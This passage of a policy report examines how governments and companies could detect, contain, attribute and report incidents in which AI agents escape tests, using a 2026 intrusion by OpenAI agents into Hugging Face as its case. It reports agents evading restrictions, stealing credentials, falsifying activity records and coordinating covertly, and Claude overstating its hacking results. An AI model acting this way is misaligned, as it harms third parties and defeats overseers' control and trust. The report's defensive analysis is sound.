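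Somani and colleagues describe problems that arise before an incident is escalated. Experts do not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, or which warning signs matter most. Developers do most of the testing and monitoring, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. An open model may have no one monitoring it. The researchers recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, and that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

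Companies have begun to fill part of this gap. OpenAI promised severity triggers after the July intrusion, and in October 2026 the American agencies recommended that every developer of highly capable agents adopt severity criteria. With these, a company's own staff would know when to act, but companies and governments would still lack a common threshold. A developer that sets its own threshold also has a reason to set it high, because crossing it may mean stopping profitable work and telling outsiders.

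### Costly or impossible

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, addresses catastrophes that would overwhelm a single company's plan. He uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible", but he treats the two cases separately. A response plan is useless if regaining control is impossible, so work done beforehand has to turn impossible cases into costly ones. For instance, engineers could ensure that people can always shut down a power station by hand, whatever its software does. This distinction resembles the one Stix and colleagues draw between Bounded and Strict loss of control.

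Gruetzemacher further divides the costly cases by cause. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems may interact too fast for people to oversee, or coordinate in ways nobody intended. For these cases he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interruptions that people can quickly reset, like the halts that stop share trading when prices fall steeply. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to control it. For these he recommends escalating in steps, each requiring more senior approval, and keeping every measure in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone.

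The measures come in three classes:

- Class 0 measures are local and affect at most a single data centre. The developer can usually take them without help.
- Class 1 measures interrupt important infrastructure, for example by shutting down groups of data centres or parts of a network.
- Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including electricity. Gruetzemacher expects that this would harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water, and reserves it for cases in which people are about to lose power over their own future.

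The response to the July 2026 intrusion belongs in Class 0 by size, although the intrusion was much too small to meet Gruetzemacher's definition of a loss of control. The cause of the intrusion is harder to classify. The agents got around their restrictions and tried to falsify records of what they had done, which seems adversarial. But they also started coordinating through a message board that nobody had meant to give them, which is one of Gruetzemacher's signs of an accident. He acknowledges that the categories can overlap and that he does not explain how responders would tell them apart.

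That omission matters because responders should restore service fairly soon after an accident, but against an adversary they should wait for proof that restoring it is safe. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations in early July as if the incident were an accident that required only a restart.

Of Gruetzemacher's scenarios, the closest to agents spreading across networks is a swarm of moderately capable agents that copy themselves onto cloud services and household devices and are together hard to eradicate. He warns that Class 1 measures work only if the authorities can reach the machines the agents depend on, which they probably can't do with consumer devices. The framework is therefore least useful against the small, cheap models that Anthropic expects to be the first to spread this way.

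### When to escalate, and when to stop

Gruetzemacher suggests that officials should move up a class of measures once the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the next measure would cause. Somani and colleagues could not find a threshold of this kind.

Suppose that disconnecting part of a cloud provider's network would cost $500 million. Agents there have done $50 million of damage so far, and the total doubles every three days. Under this rule, officials would wait about ten days, until the damage reached $500 million, and then disconnect, for a total cost of $1 billion. Disconnecting at once would have cost $550 million, including the damage already done. But if the damage had stopped at $100 million, waiting would have saved $450 million. An official who cannot tell which will happen does tolerably well by waiting, because the total stays below twice the cost of acting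 at once.

The calculation assumes that the disconnection works as well on the tenth day as on the first, but by then the agents might have reached other providers, which officials would also have to disconnect. For this kind of incident, the damage officials expect is a better guide than the damage they have already counted, though it is much easier to get wrong.

Gruetzemacher is more convincing about the end of an incident. He separates containing the agents from neutralising them, and argues that officials who restore services after only containing them will face roughly the same problem again. The older plans also put both steps before restoring services, but they were written for organisations that can keep a server offline until it is clean. Maersk, for example, could rebuild its computers while staff worked on paper. A government that had disconnected a national network would be under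 pressure to restore it within hours, even if the search for the agents was unfinished.

Four of these documents set out a course of action that people could follow:

| Plan | What starts it | Who acts | What they isolate | When it is over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | An event meets the organisation's criteria for an incident | Incident handlers; leaders may decide on major shutdowns | Whatever the handlers choose, with some steps automatic | The incident meets criteria for closing it, and the team has written an after-action report |
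| CISA | Confirmed malicious activity that may be a major incident | The federal agency, in close contact with CISA | Affected machines and parts of the network | CISA has checked the agency's report and closed the case |
| CoSAI | An alert, complaint or supplier's warning about an AI system | AI engineers under an incident commander | The model, its tools or its riskier features | The repaired model passes its checks, and staff finish the follow-up work |
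| Gruetzemacher, accidental | AI systems exceed a limit set in advance | Automatic circuit breakers | Connections between systems, from one site up to several countries | Systems pass checks in a restricted "safe mode" |
| Gruetzemacher, adversarial | An AI system works against human control | Officials, more senior at each step | Single systems, then networks and data centres, then power | Officials verify that the threat is gone |

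The first three plans end when one organisation's systems are in order. Nelson and colleagues, for example, ask responders to identify every affected machine within the organisation. This makes sense for a company, which has no power over anyone else's machines, but an outbreak could continue long after every well-run organisation it hit had closed its case, as Conficker did for a decade. Only Gruetzemacher's plan covers the incident as a whole, and he has left out how countries would coordinate, so it is unclear who would declare a worldwide incident over.

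### Are the responders fast enough?

All the plans except the circuit breakers give people time to confer. A natural objection is that AI agents won't allow that time, and Gruetzemacher concedes that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can decide what to do.

The deadlines in CISA's playbook show the difficulty. A federal agency has an hour to report an incident after identifying it, and CISA has another hour to send back a tracking number and a risk rating. By SANS's estimate, AI attackers could do in those two hours what would take a human intruder about twelve working days. The agency can disconnect a server in the meantime, but CISA wants agencies to coordinate closely with it when they contain a major incident, which an inexperienced team might take as a reason to wait.

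As a partial answer, Nelson and colleagues suggest that security tools could automatically quarantine malicious software or move a compromised computer to an isolated network, and that organisations could authorise their internet and cloud providers in advance to act for them in certain kinds of incident. They would still let staff choose measures by hand. Circuit breakers would take this automation further. Gruetzemacher wants them to disconnect systems by default if the breaker itself fails. OpenAI would be adopting the same principle if it completed its tool for ending an evaluation when nobody answers an alert.

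His framework has a gap here, however. He generally recommends automatic measures for accidents and step-by-step approval for adversaries, so officials would use the slower procedure against the opponent most likely to exploit a delay. He has good reason to require approval, since a false alarm could cut off a country's electricity. He does allow automatic shutdowns, with very high thresholds, for cases in which people may already have lost the ability to act. In less extreme cases, officials facing an adversary would still have to work through the approvals.

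The agents' speed accounts for little of the time lost in July 2026, which weakens the objection. Automatic tools might have shortened the hours the agents spent inside Hugging Face's network, but OpenAI had received a clear warning two weeks earlier. The people who had that warning did not stop the test, and a faster tool would have helped only if it had been set to stop authorised tests too. Anthropic forecasts that agents on household devices would spread slowly, which would also leave time for a meeting.

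NotPetya is the best evidence that some incidents move too fast for a committee, because it crippled Maersk's offices before one could have met. Speed is therefore a serious problem inside a single network, where software can spread as fast as the connections allow, but less of one between organisations. The automatic measures that Nelson and colleagues describe mostly apply inside a network, where speed matters most, and isolating one computer by mistake is easy to undo.

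### Can anyone contain what they cannot see?

AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after agents broke out of tests in the summer of 2026. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do, and that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see. Somani and colleagues warned a year earlier that containment may fail if an AI system has gained significant control over resources before anybody notices.

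Gruetzemacher takes nearly the opposite view. He leaves detection out of his framework and writes that a response should work even if detection works badly. His measures act on the data centres, networks and power that all AI systems need, so officials wouldn't have to know exactly where the agents were.

Taken literally, Verma's claim is too strong. Maersk's staff contained NotPetya by disconnecting the whole company, without a reliable list of infected computers. But the lack of a list did the company serious harm, as the AI Safety Institute predicts for people who can control a system without observing it. Responders who can't tell which machines are affected have to switch off more of them. Gruetzemacher accepts this when he says that indiscriminate disruption may be necessary. He also wants extremely high confidence in the evidence before anyone takes Class 2 measures, and officials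 could hardly have that if detection were working badly. His most drastic measures therefore depend on detection, which he set aside.

The events of July 2026 partly support Verma. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, so the attack could not have prompted it to stop them. But its monitoring had worked on 27 June, and better detection would have given OpenAI another alert of a kind it had already decided was no reason to stop.

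Poor detection may do the most harm when responders think they have finished. CISA treats containment as successful when there are no new signs of compromise, but this test is reliable only if responders would notice such signs. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on machines that nobody is monitoring. Agents could stay quiet for a long time on household devices whose owners have never looked for signs of an intruder and wouldn't recognise them.

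## How would responders find out who is behind the agents?

Responders can disconnect a machine without knowing who is attacking it, but they will soon want to know whom to call and whether to expect more attacks. When the attackers are AI agents, responders need to find out which model or software is acting, whose account or machines are running it, and whether anyone intended the attack.

The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion turned out to be two OpenAI models running on OpenAI's own computers, and no person had wanted them to attack. An investigator who knew only part of this could easily have reached the wrong conclusion. Someone who knew only that an OpenAI model was involved would have had reason to suspect one of OpenAI's many customers. Someone who knew that the agents ran on OpenAI's computers might have suspected that the company had decided to attack Hugging Face. And anyone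 who judged by what the agents did, which included stealing credentials, would have assumed that a person wanted them to do it.

Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes between the machine used in an attack, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. In his example, a Chinese citizen in Greece takes control of someone else's computer in Arkansas and uses it to attack a US Defense Department computer. He belongs to a Russian crime group, whose leader recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence who mentioned having problems with that particular Defense Department site. Lin thinks one could plausibly blame Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and that choosing between them is partly a political judgement.

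In Lin's example a person is at the keyboard, but there may be nobody at the keyboard in an attack by agents. Lin observes that investigators often presume malice because the behaviour they see is very unlikely to have another cause. That presumption works reasonably well for human attackers but would have failed in July 2026. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment in cyber operations that AI systems initiate on behalf of states. Establishing one of these does not establish the others.

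When agents copy themselves, it is even harder to tell who is behind them from the machines they run on. If they have spread across household devices, those machines belong to thousands of people, nearly all of them victims like Karen.

### How investigators build a case

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), the standard account of attribution, describes it as gradually reducing uncertainty on three levels.

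At the technical level, investigators ask how the attackers got in and what they left behind. They look at network addresses, reused software, language settings and working hours. American prosecutors found that servers used by five Chinese officers stopped checking for instructions at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. At the operational level, analysts combine such traces with other information and develop competing explanations of what kind of attacker they face. If an attack needed rare equipment to rehearse, they can rule out most criminals. At the strategic level, senior people ask who was responsible and why, and look for flaws in the analysis.

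Investigators are usually less certain about who was behind an intrusion and why than about how it happened. Log files may show exactly how an intruder entered, but they rarely reveal a motive. Investigators therefore need other sources, and governments have more of them. After intruders stole data from American agencies and universities in the late 1990s, a military team added intercepted communications and human sources to the forensic evidence. It also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan conclude that capable states can attribute sophisticated attacks better than any company can. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, writes that states have since become better at attribution, often with companies' help.

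Agents weaken some of the technical clues. They can work at any hour, so their activity need not match their operators' working hours. Rid and Buchanan already considered working hours easy to fake, and *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) rates round-the-clock activity as a poor sign of an AI system because it is easy to mimic. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can resemble known hacking groups closely enough to make identifying attackers by their habits unreliable.

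*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which agents used standard tools but left distinct traces. Google's researchers found that automated attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). Responders may therefore find it fairly easy to tell that an agent attacked them and much harder to tell whose it was. For example, Google's term "Russian-speaking" describes the attackers' language but leaves open which country, if any, they worked for.

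### How governments say how sure they are

The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes two ways in which British intelligence analysts express doubt. They use fixed terms for the probability that a statement is true. "Likely" means about 55 to 75 per cent, "highly likely" about 80 to 90, and "almost certain" about 95 or more, but never 100. They also rate their confidence in that estimate as high, moderate or low, according to how sound its basis is. An analyst can consider something highly likely but have low confidence in the estimate because it rests on a few thin sources.

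In an incident involving agents, this would let officials answer each question separately. On the second day they might say that a particular company's model was almost certainly acting, that one of its customers was likely running it, and that there was a realistic possibility (40 to 50 per cent) that the customer had not intended the attack. A minister who heard only "we are fairly sure it was them" might order retaliation based on the first judgement.

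Governments often wait until they have the highest level of confidence before publicly naming a culprit. When they blamed Russia for the 2022 attack on the satellite company Viasat, a British official called "almost certain" a very high bar, and ITPro's *Five Eyes and US governments finally confirm Russia was behind Ukrainian government* reports that this standard delayed the announcement. In SC Magazine's *Nation state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks*, a speaker describes White House attributions, including the one for NotPetya, as made with "100 percent" confidence, a level the British scale does not include.

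When a government says it is confident about who carried out a cyberattack, the public usually has to trust it. In October 2016, American officials announced that they were confident Russia had hacked the Democratic National Committee, but their statement included no evidence, as *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* points out. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* found that governments only sometimes cited technical evidence and rarely stated a level of confidence.

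Responders do not always name a culprit. According to RUSI's *Speaking Without Escalating*, the British government made no public attribution after a ransomware attack in 2025 that closed Jaguar Land Rover's factories for five weeks and cost nearly £2 billion. Rid and Buchanan expect governments to put more effort into attribution when the damage is greater, but victims of an agent outbreak cannot count on a government to announce who did it.

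### What a provider's records can add

If agents use a commercial model, its provider has evidence that neither the victim nor an intelligence agency would normally see. The best-documented example is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a handful of cases.

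Anthropic could read the operators' messages to Claude, in which they claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be running defensive tests. It could also see that activity peaked at thousands of requests, often several a second. Claude was taking in far more data than it wrote out, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it. From this evidence, Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

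These records established which model was acting and which accounts were using it. They are also strong evidence of intent, because people had chosen the targets and approved each escalation. A victim would have seen only the incoming commands.

Even so, investigators need to check a provider's records against the victims'. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. An investigator who believed the transcripts would have counted break-ins that never happened. Anthropic also saw only the group's use of Claude, not anything the operators may have done with another company's model.

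The published case is weakest in linking the accounts to China. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored but gave no grounds for it. It also did not name a victim or publish network addresses or file signatures that other organisations could have looked for in their own logs. Outsiders therefore could not check the attribution, or even confirm independently that the intrusions had taken place.

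Lin gives the security firm Mandiant's 2013 report on a Chinese hacking group as an example of how to do this. Mandiant described traffic from Shanghai, keyboards set to simplified Chinese, and a nearby military unit with a matching mission. It also spelled out the alternative explanation, that a secret, well-funded organisation had been doing the same work just outside the unit's gates. Readers could examine that evidence and disagree, whereas readers of Anthropic's report can only decide whether they trust the company.

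The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its online summary, which had said the AI made thousands of requests per second. The summary now describes thousands of requests, often several per second, which agrees with the full report. Readers have no logs to check either document against.

Anthropic had some reasons to withhold details. Victims may not want publicity, and details can help attackers avoid detection next time. The operators also relied mostly on freely available tools, so a list of file signatures might have been less useful than usual. But Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing details makes an attribution more credible, lets others improve it, and helps them defend themselves. Publication can also disrupt the attackers. One group dismantled its operation within an hour of a report by the security firm Kaspersky. A provider that cannot publish could let independent reviewers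 read its records, as OpenAI did for part of the July intrusion.

AI providers are likely to do much more of the work of identifying who is behind the agents. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse covers dozens of groups that the company has given its own labels.

### When the model runs on someone else's machine

Responders can sometimes trace the user of an open model, because many people use these models through hosting companies, which keep accounts and logs much as Anthropic does. But if somebody runs a copy on their own computers, the developer has no records of it.

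Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists, found that outside observers can see less as agents move from cloud services to local machines. The interviewees had the most confidence in monitoring traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models. This could reveal an agent that keeps calling a model run by one of those companies, but not one that runs its own copy of a model. The researchers thought detecting an AI system as it copied itself across infrastructure would be hard without a regulator's access to private data. They acknowledged that nobody has tested their methods on a real loss of control.

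Investigators would have to trace the operator through the machines running the agents. If the operator rented them, the data centre has customer and payment records. If the operator hijacked them, their owners may let investigators examine them, which could lead to the next machine in the chain. Investigators can also compute a hash of the model file, a short value that changes if the file does, and compare it with those of published models. A match would identify the model but reveal almost nothing about who was behind it, because anyone could have downloaded the same file.

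An agent that runs entirely on a compromised machine may have left its instructions and working notes there, so the victim could have evidence of intent that only a provider would otherwise hold.

### Should agents carry identification?

Attribution would be easier if agents identified themselves. An agent ID would identify the agent and whoever is responsible for it, and other people could look up the ID in a registry. If the operator's software also digitally signed the agent's requests, websites could check that the ID was genuine.

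*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attack traffic in July 2026 gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as the provider and ask it to intervene.

The privacy objection is that every law-abiding user would have to be identifiable all the time so that investigators could trace a small number of agents. Websites could then link the tasks a person's agents carry out on different sites. Lin similarly points out that tools for anonymous browsing obstruct investigators but also protect people who discuss controversial politics.

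Attackers could leave the label off or steal someone else's. A signature proves only that the sender had the right key. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and worked through outside accounts, so even if the company had registered them, their requests might well have arrived unlabelled or under another name.

Identification would work best when the operator is honest and the agent's misbehaviour is ordinary. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests. That company could look up the operator and ask it to stop the agent. Websites could also treat unlabelled agents with more suspicion, though this would penalise people who have good reasons for staying anonymous.

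Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent to the account behind it without advance registration. The victim can see what the agent does but not which account it uses, and the model provider that holds the account can't see what the agent does elsewhere. An authorised body, such as the police, therefore places distinctive text where the agent will read it, perhaps an invented reference number in a support message. If the agent passes the text to its model, the text appears in the provider's logs. The authorised body then asks providers to search their logs from a short period for the text, and a provider that finds a match can warn the operator or suspend the account.

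The researchers tested this on agents that held conversations, read web pages and attempted hacking challenges. Exact markers identified the right session almost every time when the operator was not trying to avoid detection. The researchers also developed markers based on the meaning of the text for operators who were trying to avoid it, and found these robust too. They ran these experiments on their own data, not on a large provider's live records.

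The method protects ordinary users better than compulsory labels would, because the provider runs the search itself and shows the authorised body only possible matches. But it depends on honest providers that keep logs, and it does not cover people who run models on their own machines. Even a perfect match identifies only an account, which may belong to a criminal, a careless company or someone whose password a criminal has stolen.

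A marker might have shortened the July investigation. It can be any unusual piece of text that the agent has read, so in principle Hugging Face could have sent providers a unique file name from its own systems after the attack. OpenAI would have found the name only if it had searched the logs of its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts. The companies instead made the connection on 20 July by comparing stolen credentials.

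### What can be done before anyone knows

People who argue about whether attribution matters are often thinking of different decisions. Rid and Buchanan write that almost any legal, diplomatic or military response to an attack requires identifying the offender first. TaoSecurity's *Five Reasons Attribution Matters* (2014) agrees about policies meant to make others change their behaviour, but calls reducing vulnerabilities "attribution free" in a sense. Lin's answer is that the kind of attribution people need depends on what they want to do. Applied to agents, these arguments lead to roughly this division:

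| Decision | What responders need to know first |
|---|---|
| Disconnect affected machines, fix flaws and replace credentials | Which of their own systems the agents have reached |
| Warn other possible victims | What the agents' activity looks like |
| Ask a provider to stop the agents | Which provider's model they use, and preferably which account |
| Ask a data centre to cut off a customer | Which machines the agents run on |
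| Plan a joint clean-up with a developer whose test went wrong | Whose agents they are, and that the developer did not intend the attack |
| Prosecute somebody | Who was responsible and, for many offences, what they intended |
| Impose sanctions or retaliate | Which government was responsible, with high confidence |

The most urgent decisions need the least attribution. This is encouraging for companies, which will mostly face decisions of that kind. It is less encouraging for governments, which may have to consider retaliation before they know who is responsible, as the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise did. Rid and Buchanan warn that political events can move faster than an investigation, and that less time means worse attribution. Their warning supports taking months to attribute an attack, as Britain and the United States did before blaming Russia for the NotPetya attack.

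A company that ignores attribution during the first days may make it impossible later. Rebuilding a machine can destroy the traces on it, and Chocron and colleagues assume that providers keep their logs for only a limited time. Even responders who don't know whose agents they are facing can copy the affected disks before wiping them and ask every provider that might be involved to preserve its records.

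## Which organisations must coordinate, and what can they share?

During the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI had the agents' messages and Hugging Face had the damaged servers, and it took nine days from the agents' first command there for the two companies to connect them. An incident that reached more companies would scatter the evidence further. Roughly, the parties would be these:

| Party | What it can see | What it can do |
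|---|---|---|
| AI developer | The agents' requests and accounts, if they use its model | Stop those agents, and search its logs for the victims |
| Cloud host | Who rents a machine and how much traffic it sends, but little of what is on it | Cut off a customer, or save a copy of the machine |
| Tool supplier | Flaws in its own product, and complaints from customers | Fix the flaw and warn everyone who uses the product |
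| Victim | What the agents did on its machines | Shut them out and keep the evidence |
| National cyber agency | Reports from several victims, and sometimes intelligence | Notice that separate cases are connected, and warn others |
| Foreign counterparts | The same, for victims in their own countries | Reach companies and owners that nobody abroad can compel |

The developer and the victim hold the most useful evidence, but they may never have dealt with each other. Suppliers are easier to bring in because software companies have privately reported flaws to one another for decades. These companies have had very little practice at warning an organisation they don't know that an agent may be inside its network, and in early July OpenAI could not have known which organisation to warn.

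A national agency starts with the least evidence of its own, but it is the only party in the table that might hear from all the others, if they decide to report.

### CISA's voluntary procedure

In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which sets out a procedure for reporting incidents and flaws "associated with AI systems". That wording is broad enough to include an attack by somebody else's agents. CISA describes the process as voluntary. The JCDC, or Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, is the group through which CISA works with companies, other parts of government and foreign partners.

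Suppose Hugging Face had used the playbook on Monday 13 July, the day of the agents' last recorded action. The steps would have been roughly these:

1. The security team works through a checklist: what happened, how the team noticed, which systems the attack affected, what harm it did and what the company has done so far. The team adds technical traces, such as network addresses and the names of suspicious accounts and servers.
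2. The team removes personal information that has nothing to do with the threat.
3. It marks how far the agency may pass the report on. The usual labels are those of the Traffic Light Protocol, which run from red (only the people who receive it) to clear (anyone).
4. CISA analyses the report, compares it with what it already knows, and passes the useful parts to partners who can act on them.

The last step might have shortened the July investigation. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of OpenAI's package server before 20 July. If they had found it by the 13th, and CISA had asked the large AI developers whether anyone recognised it, OpenAI could have had its answer a week earlier. But CISA would have had to think of asking AI developers when Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI would also have had to search the records of its internal tests, and neither CISA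 nor OpenAI had a duty to take these steps.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much companies use the procedure, because much of what they send is confidential. CISA asked partners to incorporate the playbook into their own response plans and suggest improvements. The playbook dates from January 2025, before any developer's agents had broken out of a test and into another company. Its users therefore have to adapt it for incidents where the attacker is an AI developer that would probably be willing to help.

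### The law behind it

Companies that share information this way rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (known in the field as CISA 2015, since it has the same initials as the agency). Under the act, nobody can sue a company for sharing technical signs of a threat, as long as it follows the rules on removing personal information. Competitors can exchange such signs without breaking antitrust law. A trade secret keeps its legal protection after the company shares it, and the public cannot obtain it through a freedom-of-information request. The protections cover sharing between companies as well as with the government, so two companies that suspect a connection can compare evidence without involving an agency.

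The act leaves two large gaps for incidents of this kind. First, it protects a company for sharing information, but not for anything the company did beforehand. A developer that tells a victim "those agents are ours" cannot be sued for passing on the server names, but the victim can still sue over the break-in. Second, the act expressly creates no duty to share information or to warn anyone based on what a company or agency has received.

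What counts as a technical sign of a threat is also less clear when the attacker is an AI agent. Addresses, stolen accounts and descriptions of an exploited flaw clearly count. An agent's written reasoning is harder to classify, although it may be the best evidence of motive.

The act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. It lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*), and the present extension came with a stopgap spending bill in September. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*), and the White House also wants a long renewal. The main obstacle, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate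 stalemate* (2026), is that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

Supporters of renewal warn that a lapse would discourage companies from sharing and disrupt the exchange of warnings in real time. Doc McConnell of the security firm Finite State told The IT Nerd that even short extensions are "counterproductive", since the United States relies on voluntary sharing for its collective security. The 2025 lapse might offer evidence of this, though a short gap that everyone expected Congress to close may not have changed companies' habits. Their lawyers could become more cautious during a longer one. An exercise organiser could test this quickly by announcing that the act expired at midnight and asking the company's lawyer whether the security team may still send its list of addresses to a competitor.

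The government has also been looking for ways to get more reports. In mid-July, while Hugging Face was still cleaning up, the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about security flaws (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). On 12 November, a federal AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026, citing Reuters). Both efforts address the problem as hospitals and water companies face it, which CISA's first AI exercise in 2024 did not.

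### What AI developers have agreed to tell each other

The oldest information-sharing arrangement between AI developers is an agreement at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all the members had signed by March 2025, after the forum spent about a year working out the agreement's scope with their experts and lawyers.

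The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out three kinds of information that the Forum's members can share. The first is flaws in models, such as ways of getting around their safeguards. The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model. The third is "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including hacking and acting autonomously.

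The agreement doesn't fit well when a developer's own agents have attacked somebody, because it treats a threat as something that happens to a model, and in July the models were the attackers. OpenAI could still have reported its agents' behaviour in June as a capability of concern, and other developers might then have checked their own tests for improvised message boards. That would have been valuable because agents from Anthropic, Google and Meta also reached real companies during tests in 2026.

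It would not have helped Hugging Face, which is not a member. Members may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, including improving their safeguards, evaluating their models and preparing their response plans. All nine are ways for a company to make its own models and systems safer or to do research, and none covers warning an outside company. A member that learned from a competitor's report that a third company was in danger would presumably have to ask for permission before telling it, which is better to know before an incident than during one.

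The Frontier Model Forum defends the agreement's narrow scope by arguing that if it covered everything, members would send each other a lot of material that nobody had time to read, and the specialists who could use it might stop taking part. This is a reasonable argument for a group whose job is to learn from experience. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the forum's progress update from February 2026, lists security flaws, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and improved safety procedures among the things members have exchanged. The forum also says that these exchanges have led to real improvements, but the results are harder to judge because it gives no example that an outsider could check. It planned to try sharing with other AI companies next, and to explore channels with governments.

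The July intrusion led dozens of companies, headed by Nvidia, to announce the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July to develop open-source AI tools for defenders (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). In August the alliance announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, through which members would share information about threats involving agents (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not in the alliance when it launched (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*). Those three companies ran most of the agents that broke into other organisations in 2026, so the exchange would lack the records that victims most need.

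The same three companies have instead been working with each other. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that safety partnerships with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been running for several weeks (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they also plan a standards body without government oversight, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its standards could eventually include one for warning victims. Until then, the developers of the most capable models have different channels from many of the companies that might be attacked.

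### What developers have to report

The arrangements described so far are voluntary, but some AI developers also have legal duties to report serious incidents. The three best-known sets of rules differ considerably in how quickly they require a report.

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it. They should send a first report within two days if their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

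California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has happened.

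The July intrusion shows what these deadlines would mean in practice. The clock could have started with OpenAI's warning of 27 June, or on 20 July, when the company learned of the connection with Hugging Face. The table assumes, generously, that the June warning counted as a reportable incident and that New York's law was already in force:

| Rules | Time allowed | Report due if the clock started on 27 June | Report due if it started on 20 July |
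|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 30 June | 23 July |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 2 July | 25 July |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 12 July | 4 August |

If the deadlines were counted from June, New York's and Europe's would have fallen well before the attack began on 11 July, and California's a day after it began. If they were counted from 20 July, none would have made a difference, because the attack was over and OpenAI made its role public on the 21st.

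The June warning probably wasn't reportable. California's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires that somebody has been killed or injured, or that a catastrophe has begun, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The one part that might apply covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI's agents were in a test designed to provoke hacking, but not the hacking of OpenAI, so it is unclear whether the exclusion applies. In Europe, it is also unclear how far the duty to report extends to models that a company runs only internally. The on-call staff saw no need to stop the test, so they were unlikely to call the authorities.

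All three sets of rules send the report to a public authority, and none requires the developer to warn the victim, so even a prompt report would not have gone to Hugging Face. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as generally running one way, from the company to the authority. An authority could pass the warning on, but on 30 June it would have had no victim to warn, because the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face.

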